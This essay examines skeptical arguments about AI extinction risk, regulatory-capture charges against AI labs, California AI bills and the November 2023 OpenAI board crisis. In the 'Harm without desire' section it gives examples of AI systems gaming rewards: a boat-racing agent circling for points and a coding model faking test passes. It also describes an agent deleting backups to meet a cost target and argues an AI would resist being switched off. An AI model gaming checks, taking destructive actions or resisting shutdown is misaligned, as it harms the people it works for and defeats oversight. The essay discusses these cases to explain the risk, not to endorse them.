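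These findings contradict the claim that a predictor can learn only which words tend to follow which, but they don't support much grander claims. Choosing a rhyme a line ahead is very far from plotting for months against people who are trying to stop you. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and Lindsey's team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method approximates the model with a more readable substitute, which misses part of what the model does.

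Some of the mechanisms were odd enough to encourage a skeptic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation came from the text people write about arithmetic and did not match how the model had computed the answer. Engineers are right to distrust a chatbot's statements about itself, whether it claims to have feelings or denies having goals.

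### Whether the models are intelligent

Another form of the objection is that the models cannot be dangerous because they are not intelligent. Many researchers agree that they are not intelligent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, in which only 29 percent thought that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

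The respondents came from language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields, and most worked or studied at universities. The survey team recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the 71 percent describes those who chose to answer and may not hold for the whole profession. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them left soon after the background questions. The team suspects that some found it hard to define intelligence.

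Respondents also chose the criteria they considered part of intelligence. Generalization came first, with 86 percent, followed by adaptability and reasoning at 83 percent each. Between 54 and 59 percent thought current systems lacked each of these. The figures were lower for some abilities that matter more directly to the argument about danger. Only 32 percent said the systems lacked the ability to achieve goals, which the survey defined as accomplishing set objectives and optimizing for specific tasks, and the same share said they lacked problem solving in familiar areas. However, 58 percent said they lacked planning. Respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think the ability was present, and Højer and colleagues think respondents were reluctant to state what the systems could not do.

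So a researcher could deny that a language model was intelligent and still think it could carry out an assigned objective. The survey also had no question about extinction. Respondents were less skeptical about future systems built on similar technology, and the worry in the pause letter was about such systems, those more powerful than GPT-4.

Aaronson, who was on leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, thought some supporters of the pause were inconsistent about GPT's intelligence. He asked how people who had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" could suddenly declare it an existential danger. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and describes a system that strings words together without grasping their meaning. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, then GPT-5 ought to be safer, and the labs should build it quickly.

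His question is a good one for anyone who changed position overnight. But even if the danger comes from a system's mistakes, it can grow as the system improves, because people trust a better system with more. People wouldn't let a program run a power station if it failed half the time, but they might if it failed once in ten thousand times, and then the rare failure would matter a great deal.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had not changed their position. In a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harms of "so-called AI" were already present and came from the people and companies deploying it. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability, and an end to exploitative labor practices. Their view fits the claim that a language model is only a tool that people use. That claim is a sound basis for deciding whom to hold responsible,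 and a company that connects a model to its servers should answer for the result. But being responsible for the model doesn't mean the company will be able to predict or stop what it does there.

### Harm without desire

Even if a language model has no desires, it doesn't follow that it can't threaten anyone. Engineers who say that a language model wants nothing may well be right. Nobody has shown that these systems have desires, and a model does nothing when nobody is running it.

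A chess program finds moves that beat its opponent, and finds another plan if the opponent blocks one, even though it has no wish to win. In this practical sense, a system pursues a goal when it keeps adjusting what it does until it reaches a particular result. A language model running in a loop can do the same with a task it is given, and can carry its plan from one step to the next by writing it into the text it reads at the next step.

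Suppose a company tells such an agent to cut its monthly computing bill of $10,000 by 30 percent. The agent finds that it could save $1,500 by switching off idle machines and $3,200 by deleting backups. Only deleting the backups would meet the $3,000 target by itself, so the agent deletes them, without any hostility toward the company. The instruction didn't mention the backups because a human employee would have known to keep them. A model may also say they should be kept if somebody asks, but that knowledge protects the backups only if it affects which command the model writes.

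Training by reward can create the same gap between what people measure and what they want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a simple case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players earned by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. The program had no understanding of racing and was incapable of intending to cheat. A coding model rewarded for passing tests could similarly write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.

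Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument in TIME, on a larger scale. Like the paper-clip machine, the AI he described would have no reason to spare people if it could use their atoms for something else, even though it would not hate them. It also would not need to fear death to have a reason to avoid being switched off, since staying on helps with almost any task.

Even a model trained only to predict text could do damage in a loop with a program that runs whatever it writes. Human writing contains many stories in which a hacker breaks into a network or a machine turns on its makers. A model that convincingly continues a story about a hacker will write the hacker's commands. The program will run those commands even though they were written as fiction, and any damage to the network will be the same whether or not the model "meant" it.

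None of this amounts to extinction, which would require an AI to pursue a harmful plan for a long time, recover from its own mistakes and defeat people who had noticed and were trying to stop it. AutoGPT could not do this in 2023, and an engineer who watched it get stuck in loops had good grounds for thinking that GPT-4 was not about to take over the world. But those grounds concerned one system and would weaken if later agents became more reliable, whereas the claim that a text predictor could never be a threat was supposed to hold however good the predictor became. Engineers can still argue that somebody would notice the missing backups and switch the agent off, but they would have to explain how people will supervise an agent that works faster than they can read.

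## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the charge of regulatory capture

Many Hacker News users also objected to the people giving the warnings. This objection became prominent on 30 May 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published the one-sentence statement, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.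 *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed. The center checked each name by email or personal contact and so avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the organizers of the pause letter.

The statement did not call for a pause or any other policy, and gave no estimate of how likely extinction was, so people could sign it for quite different reasons. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), two days after the statement appeared, that he did not think AI would cause extinction. He had signed because he thought AI was a serious risk of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war. He expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

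Other critics disputed the statement's ranking of AI extinction risk as a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023) accepted that the year's leap in capabilities brought new risks, but argued that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems people face. On Hacker News, commenters more often argued about what the signatories stood to gain.

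### Licences and a missing moat

Two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had testified before a US Senate committee. In written testimony quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for AI models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". In person, he went further and proposed a new agency that could revoke a developer's licence. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, senators who normally berate technology executives received him warmly. The committee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

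Altman's opponents thought he was asking Congress to protect his company. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called the licensing proposal "Sam Altman's regulatory moat", using the business term for an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. It predicted high compliance costs, less competition and a smaller American lead over China.

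Software people were already arguing about moats because of a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published it on 4 May. A Google researcher had written it, and the editors stressed that it was one employee's opinion, which they did not share. The researcher argued that free models built by outsiders would outcompete both companies. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months before, and people with ordinary computers were improving it at a speed that alarmed him. He claimed that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

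Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog many Hacker News readers follow, called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while (*Leaked Google document*, 2023). He thought it was authentic and that its analysis would stand even if it wasn't. Hassabis later said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

Sam Altman argued for AI regulation in 2015, when he had no AI company, and Vice reports that an OpenAI researcher proposed a regulatory agency in April 2023. The events of that May can still look damning to a suspicious reader. Early in the month, a Google insider admitted in a memo that the big labs couldn't keep rivals out. In the middle of the month Altman, by then OpenAI's chief, asked for licences, and at the end of it he signed a warning about extinction. The memo may have given the labs a stronger reason to want licences,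 but OpenAI can't have got the idea from it.

### The reaction on Hacker News

The extinction statement reached the front page of Hacker News the day it came out. While the thread was still growing, one user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, reported that the first two comments both accused the labs of attempting regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means getting regulators to write rules that serve an industry's leading firms rather than the public. The user thought this accusation was the most common objection, though many commenters disputed it, and found the discussion surprisingly good.

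Hacker News users had already made the charge two weeks earlier, when they discussed Altman's licensing proposal. One told everyone "gravely concerned" about alignment (making AI do what people intend) to congratulate themselves on hyping science fiction and enabling regulatory capture. Another thought that if AI was really so dangerous, people like Altman should not be in charge of it. A third said he would prefer an outright ban to licences, but that OpenAI's lobbyists would never accept a ban because it would not protect the company from competitors.

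Some commenters connected the charge to the belief that a language model is only a tool. One user imagined a future GPT-7 that learns from its training text that overpopulation is a problem and that killing is wrong, and so hacks into a laboratory and creates a contagious disease that makes people infertile. Another user replied that language models are only as dangerous as the people operating them, so governments should fight crime, and that regulating AI would only make OpenAI a monopoly. This reply assumes that the model will do nothing its operator didn't intend, which is what the first user had questioned.

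Other users supported regulation, or at least thought the technology deserved caution. One did not trust the free market to restrain itself and wanted society to think carefully before acting. Another opposed Altman's proposals but warned against dismissing AI as another empty craze.

The same suspicion was common outside Hacker News. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings were good marketing for someone in Altman's position. It also reports that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested the publicity around the statement might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say in writing the laws. The headline of Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates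 a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the statement "self-serving", though the blogger acknowledged that his view of Altman might be too cynical.

### How a warning could pay

Commenters usually stated the charge in a sentence or two. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Complying with strict rules costs a small company a larger share of its income than a big one.
2. The biggest labs would therefore gain from strict rules, because some of their rivals would give up.
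3. Legislators who fear extinction are more likely to pass strict rules.
4. So the heads of the biggest labs have a financial reason to talk about extinction, whether or not they believe in it.
5. So nobody should believe them.

The first two steps are standard economics. Suppose a licence costs every developer $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 2 percent of income for a company that earns $1 billion, but twice the income of a company that earns $10 million. If enough small companies close to bring the large one $50 million in extra business, it gains:

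$50 million − $20 million = $30 million

Whether a licensing law would help the large labs depends on its details. A large lab gains no advantage if the law exempts small companies, because it pays for its licence and still faces all its rivals. It also gains no advantage if its main rivals are other large companies, which can afford licences too.

The third step is plausible, since senators did take Altman's warnings seriously. The fourth follows from the first three, but having a motive to warn of a danger doesn't prove that the warning is insincere. A doctor who recommends an operation can profit from it and still believe the patient needs it.

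### Why a motive can't settle the question

The fifth step can mean either refusing to take Altman's word for a danger or concluding that the danger isn't real. Many commenters moved from the first to the second without saying why.

Probability theory gives a precise account of what a biased speaker's warning is worth:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance he would warn if the danger were real ÷ chance he would warn if it were not)

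Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. If Altman would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, because it brings him licences, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19. The engineer is then right to ignore him, but the charge of regulatory capture is no reason to go from 5 percent to zero. The odds would fall only if Altman were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was.

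AI companies that warn of extinction may be serving their own interests, just as a roofer who says a roof needs replacing may only want the job. People can check the warning by examining how AI systems behave and by asking those without a stake in the companies.

A LessWrong user offered a good explanation of why skeptics so often skip this step. In his account, they find extinction so outlandish that they assume the warning is insincere before they have thought about it. They then look for another reason an intelligent executive would say it, and money is the obvious one.

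If he is right, these skeptics already disbelieved the warning and are using the financial motive only to explain why others make it. This can be reasonable, since an engineer who has concluded from how language models work that they can't threaten anyone will naturally wonder about Altman's motives. But the engineer's case then depends on that earlier conclusion, and more evidence of greed can't strengthen it.

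### The professors

The most common reply to the charge of capture was that most of the signatories were academics, who do not earn more when a start-up fails to get a licence. Hinton had left Google earlier that year, saying that he wanted to be free to speak about the dangers. Discounting the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei because of their financial interests still leaves Hinton's and Bengio's to explain.

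*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) made the same point about a related charge, that the companies encourage talk of extinction to distract people from the harm AI is doing now. It noted that the signatories included academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups who did not share the executives' possible interests. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has his own position to defend.

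They also looked for evidence that talk of extinction had brought the companies more investment. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had led to both the investment and the worry. The timing is consistent with that, since ChatGPT came out six months before the statement.

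Skeptics answered that professors have interests too. An Effective Altruism Forum user conceded that warning about extinction might let researchers ignore the more ordinary harms their work contributes to, since they could sign a statement and change nothing. Some academics also do paid work for AI companies or hope for grants to study AI risk. These motives are weaker than those of a chief executive or an employee with share options, and they don't all favor warning about extinction, since a researcher can also attract attention by ridiculing such warnings.

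A better answer is that the professors had read many of the same books and heard one another's arguments, so 200 of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than 200 people reaching the same conclusion independently. The statement shows that eminent researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but an engineer who wants to know whether they were right still has to examine their reasons.

### Calling your own product lethal

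Defenders of the signatories also thought it would be a strange strategy for a company to tell the public that its product might kill everyone. Voters who believed that would want to close the company rather than license it. A LessWrong user called the charge "bizarre" for this reason, since governments would sacrifice far more to prevent extinction than to prevent biased software or the loss of translators' jobs.

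Whether the strategy could pay depends on how likely a shutdown is. Suppose strict licensing would be worth $2 billion to a lab, and the warnings of its chief executive raise the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is:

0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million

Suppose also that the lab is worth $30 billion, and the warnings raise the chance of a forced shutdown by 1 percentage point. The expected loss is $300 million, so a greedy executive should keep quiet. If the chance rises by only a tenth of a point, the loss is $30 million and the warnings are very profitable. A skeptic who thinks no government would close a leading AI company can therefore regard the strategy as sensible. The defender assumes that a frightened public would act on its fear.

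The remedy Altman proposed gives the skeptic's view some support. He told the senators that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. International controls on nuclear weapons allowed a few countries to keep their arsenals while restricting everyone else. A company could similarly say its technology was as dangerous as a nuclear bomb and still hope to be among the few that governments allowed to have it.

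But most leaders of large technology companies played down the risk. If talk of extinction were so useful to their companies, one would expect more of them to join in. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven in late 2023.

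A skeptic can also explain each of these by self-interest. Meta gave its models away, so licences would have hurt it, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models. Self-interest is probably part of the explanation, but that makes motives a poor guide to the risk, because anyone who ignores Altman's warnings on account of his interests would have to ignore Zuckerberg's and Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

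Altman's later statements are harder for his defenders to explain. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that the future was going to be great. In a long essay about AI in September 2024, he did not mention extinction, and the only specific drawback he named was disruption to jobs. An Effective Altruism Forum user thought this was consistent with Altman having used the risk to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient. Altman may also have changed his mind, or given in to investors and lawyers who disliked talk of extinction. None of these explanations applies to Hinton, who had no company to protect and kept repeating his warnings.

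### What happens to open models

Skeptics argue that a licensing requirement could amount to a ban on open weights for the most capable models, even if everyone involved meant well. A company that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. The company can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. A licensing agency could order OpenAI to switch off a dangerous model on its own servers, but ordering a company to withdraw a model that thousands of people had downloaded would achieve little. To keep control, the agency would have to forbid the release in advance.

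Daniel Jeffries argues in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that licences would shut out competitors. He accuses a few AI company founders of wanting to outlaw advanced open models for this reason, and compares their campaign to earlier attempts to stamp out free software. Many Hacker News users built their careers on free software, and would lose more than money if a few companies controlled their tools.

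Hacker News users still voiced this fear in December 2025. One wrote that the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolize AI while everyone else got limited access to a censored version. Another replied that American plans to restrict access to AI by country were a major reason why China had invested in open models. Both comments treat concentrated power as the danger. That view doesn't require thinking that AI is weak, and an engineer who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to fear that a few companies will own it.

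People who worry about extinction answer that releasing a model's weights is alarming because nobody can undo it. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, publishing its weights would permanently give that ability to anyone with enough hardware. They don't usually make this argument about the open models of 2023, which were far too weak. The two sides disagree about how capable a model must be before its release becomes too dangerous, who decides, and whether a law can restrict such models without also restricting harmless, less capable ones.

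Six days after Altman's testimony, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. This did not reassure skeptics. According to the memo, open models were improving quickly, so they would soon reach any fixed threshold and need licences that some companies already had.

### What the labs did when a bill arrived

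A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a test of the regulatory capture charge. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo audits and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

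The bill covered a new model only if it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Meta's largest open model in the summer of 2024 had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

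That is well under half the limit. A start-up that trained a model for $5 million would not have had to file anything. If the labs wanted safety rules to get rid of small rivals, this bill would have been nearly useless to them, because it regulated only the labs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such matters. Anthropic objected to an early version, obtained changes, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, campaigned against the bill along with many start-up founders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

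The founders' objection to SB 1047 was stronger than the bill's thresholds suggest, because the bill could have hurt start-ups it didn't cover. Most start-ups build on models that bigger companies release instead of training large models themselves. Under the bill, the original developer could have remained responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply. A company like Meta might have stopped publishing its model weights to avoid that risk, and start-ups could have lost the free models they used.

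In its simple form, the charge is that labs talk about extinction to get strict rules, which is still hard to reconcile with the opposition of three leading companies. Skeptics can reply that the companies wanted to write the rules themselves. Altman gave them grounds for this in May 2023, when he suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law. He withdrew the remark within days.

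The reply may be true, but it changes the charge. If support for a rule shows that a company wants a moat, and opposition shows that it wants a different moat, nothing the company does could count against the charge. The charge is testable only if it implies which rules a company will support. A company seeking protection from start-ups should favor rules whose costs fall on everyone and oppose rules that apply only to large companies. The opposition to SB 1047 fits that pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike paying for regulation and being sued.

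California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

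Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. A law with that revenue threshold does little to keep new companies out, because a start-up would have to be quite successful before most of the duties applied to it. Anthropic was already publishing much of what the law requires, so it could support the bill with little extra burden while putting some pressure on less careful rivals. This gave Anthropic a commercial advantage, though a much smaller one than a monopoly.

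OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group set up in August 2025 to fight state AI laws that its backers considered burdensome. The skeptics were right that the companies would pursue their own interests, but less successful at predicting what those interests were. When legislators proposed rules to prevent catastrophe, most of the big companies used their money and influence to weaken them.

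### The blueprint of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal regulation of the most capable AI systems. In it, OpenAI warns of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In a close reading of the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI had published it the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

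OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws had in common. It also proposed a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models, and developers would have to take part. But CAISI should recommend precautions and "not approve or block deployments", according to a passage the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Thezvi, who worries about extinction, thought the blueprint was much better than he had expected.

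On Hacker News, a thread about the proposal drew four comments. In the longest, a user called the proposal a blueprint for regulatory capture, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had no moats and could only create them through fear and control. The same user complained that OpenAI had proposed mandatory evaluations without mentioning open-source AI, privacy or freedom. Another user wrote that the ruling class could not allow ordinary people to have intelligence it didn't control. A third thought the less OpenAI said the better, and users flagged the fourth comment. Four comments are too few to show what the site thought in 2026, but the main accusation had hardly changed in three years.

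In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could revoke a developer's licence, but in 2026 OpenAI proposed an evaluator with no power to block releases. Such an evaluator would do little to keep competitors out, and testing a model costs little compared with training one at the frontier. The proposal is easier to criticize for asking too little of OpenAI. A company could accept the evaluation, ignore the advice and tell customers that the government had examined its model. It might also prefer one lenient federal framework to stricter laws in several states. That would also be regulatory capture, but it would leave the public with weak rules, whereas commenters had accused the labs of seeking strict ones.

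Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, fits the original charge better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. The government would test models and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed. Anthropic's own models would have to undergo the same tests, so the company could lose as well as gain. Regulators would have to decide on open models before publication, with less evidence about how the models behave in use, and a cautious regulator would have a reason to refuse.

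## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and the demand for a mechanism

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, less than six months after he signed the extinction statement. The board had this power because a nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and OpenAI's charter gave the nonprofit a primary duty to humanity, not to investors. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details.

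The board had six members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement funds research on AI risk. Sutskever voted with the three outsiders.

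Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to quit. Sutskever then changed sides and signed a petition for Altman's return. He explained in court in 2026 that he had expected the company to be destroyed otherwise (Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026)). OpenAI announced on 22 November that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO “in principle”* (2023), called for a postmortem of how the movement had lost two places on the board of "arguably the most important company of the century".

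### The first hours on Hacker News

So many people opened the first Hacker News thread about the firing that the server struggled, and a moderator asked users to read it in a private browser window to reduce the load. A user soon asked why the story was so popular. The thread was already the third most upvoted in the site's history, with 5,341 points against 4,338 for the announcement of Steve Jobs's death in 2011 (soneca, in *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?*). But the site had grown since then. Another user compared the average score of a front-page story in the two weeks and adjusted the Jobs thread accordingly:

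4,338 × (145.54 ÷ 62.68) ≈ 10,073

By that measure, the Jobs thread was nearly twice as popular. Users gave many reasons for the interest in Altman, including the surprise, the harsh wording of the announcement and his years at Y Combinator. Several had built products on OpenAI's models and feared losing access to them. Only a few mentioned existential risk, so the points are poor evidence of how much users cared about that risk.

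In the first hours, some commenters were pleased. One wrote that Hacker News users had long complained about OpenAI's lack of openness, and that the board had apparently had enough too. Another thought Altman deserved to be fired for rushing out half-finished products. This user had asked one of OpenAI's new customized chatbots, advertised as a "100x Engineer", to write a simple game, and got only a skeleton of the code. A third was surprised to be on the side of caution for the first time in their life.

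People could also welcome Altman's firing because they disliked talk of AI doom. One user in soneca's thread said that the firing was good for the industry and that Altman had poisoned it with "relentless campaigns of fear mongering".

Others were angry from the start. One commenter predicted that the new leadership would do as much good as Greenpeace would in charge of developing nuclear power. The same commenter said that people who believed in the singularity, a point at which AI progress runs out of human control, had been wrong a decade earlier, when they blamed robots for unemployment and said the job market would not recover.

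The comparison with Greenpeace holds only if the directors wanted to stop the technology, but OpenAI's stated mission was to build it safely. Other users replied that a nonprofit's board owes its duty to the mission. They pointed out that investors and employees had signed an agreement under which the business had no obligation to make a profit, and that people with nonprofit backgrounds were a natural choice to oversee a nonprofit. This was a good answer to anyone who thought the board had exceeded its role, but it did not show that firing Altman would make AI safer.

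### The turn against effective altruism

The anger became more personal over the following days, as the directors stayed silent and the press described their backgrounds. By 21 November, Hacker News users were discussing reports of a quarrel between Altman and Toner. She had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic, and Altman had reprimanded her for it. When OpenAI's executives warned that the board might destroy the company, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with the mission.

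Many commenters found the answer outrageous. One concluded that Toner wanted OpenAI to die for humanity's sake, and others asked how she had got onto the board at all. Another saw safety as a pretext for elites who wanted to keep AI within a small circle, and warned of an "AI priesthood". Commenters had made much the same accusation against Altman in May, but now it was a reason to want him back.

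Toner's defenders quoted the charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A director who took the promise seriously could imagine the mission succeeding without the company. One user also pointed out that Altman's supporters were themselves threatening to empty the company if they didn't get their way.

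The critics' best argument was that if OpenAI collapsed, its researchers would work for someone else, perhaps someone less careful. One user compared this to the atomic bomb, which other countries would eventually have built if the United States had not. A defender answered that commercial success attracts money and rivals, so slowing the leading company might slow everyone. Neither side had a way to measure the effect, but the staff's readiness to follow Altman to Microsoft suggests firing him would not have delayed the work for long.

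The backlash spread well beyond Hacker News. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, described the board members as effective altruism enthusiasts and the movement as the loser of the affair. The Daily Beast ran an article titled *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Effective altruism already had a bad name because of Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, whom a jury had convicted of fraud at the start of the month. Even on the Effective Altruism Forum, one angry user wrote that they might as well give their money to the San Francisco Symphony. Others on the forum asked people to wait until the board's reasons were known.

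On a board of six, the two directors with ties to EA needed the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever to fire Altman. Sutskever had been thinking about removing him for at least a year.

### What the directors had against Altman

Commenters had almost no information, so they guessed. Some thought Altman had hidden from the board that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Others suspected a crime, a data leak, a plot by Microsoft, or a conflict of interest involving D'Angelo, whose company had its own chatbot business. The most popular theory was that Sutskever and the outside board members wanted to go slowly, while Altman wanted to sell products.

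A few people took the announcement literally. One user in soneca's thread thought most of the theories were overthought and almost all wrong, and that Altman had apparently just been lying to his directors. A few days later, another commenter thought the haste came from a struggle for votes. If Altman had removed Toner, the commenter reasoned, he would have had a majority and could have filled the empty seats with allies, so the directors had to act first. The New Yorker later reported that Altman had approached directors separately about replacing Toner, and that when some of them compared notes, they felt he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. A person familiar with his side of the story said he had been clumsy but not manipulative.

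Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had gathered evidence for about a year and written the board a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*).

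Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly replaced Altman, described similar conduct. She complained that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times (2026), *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). She also testified that he once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

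Altman denied this, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, found in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in haste and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

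The testimony mostly supports the users who took the announcement literally, and gives less support to the story that doomers fired Altman because they feared his technology. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed to run OpenAI during the crisis, had already said that the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Safety was still relevant. Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was unhelpful to any grand goal, including safe AGI, and directors who were supposed to supervise a dangerous technology had good reason to care whether the company's chief executive told them the truth.

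After firing Altman, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. CNA reports that Sutskever was "not excited" about the idea. The discussion gives some support to commenters who suspected that some directors would be content to see a more cautious rival in charge.

### The nuclear comparison

The first thread also contained a long argument about whether AI could kill everyone. One user had called both the fear of AI and the hope of an AI paradise matters of taste, because neither had any evidence behind it. Another asked whether that put AI in the same category as nuclear war, which many experts feared although it had never happened. A skeptic replied that nuclear war was different because anyone could describe how it would unfold:

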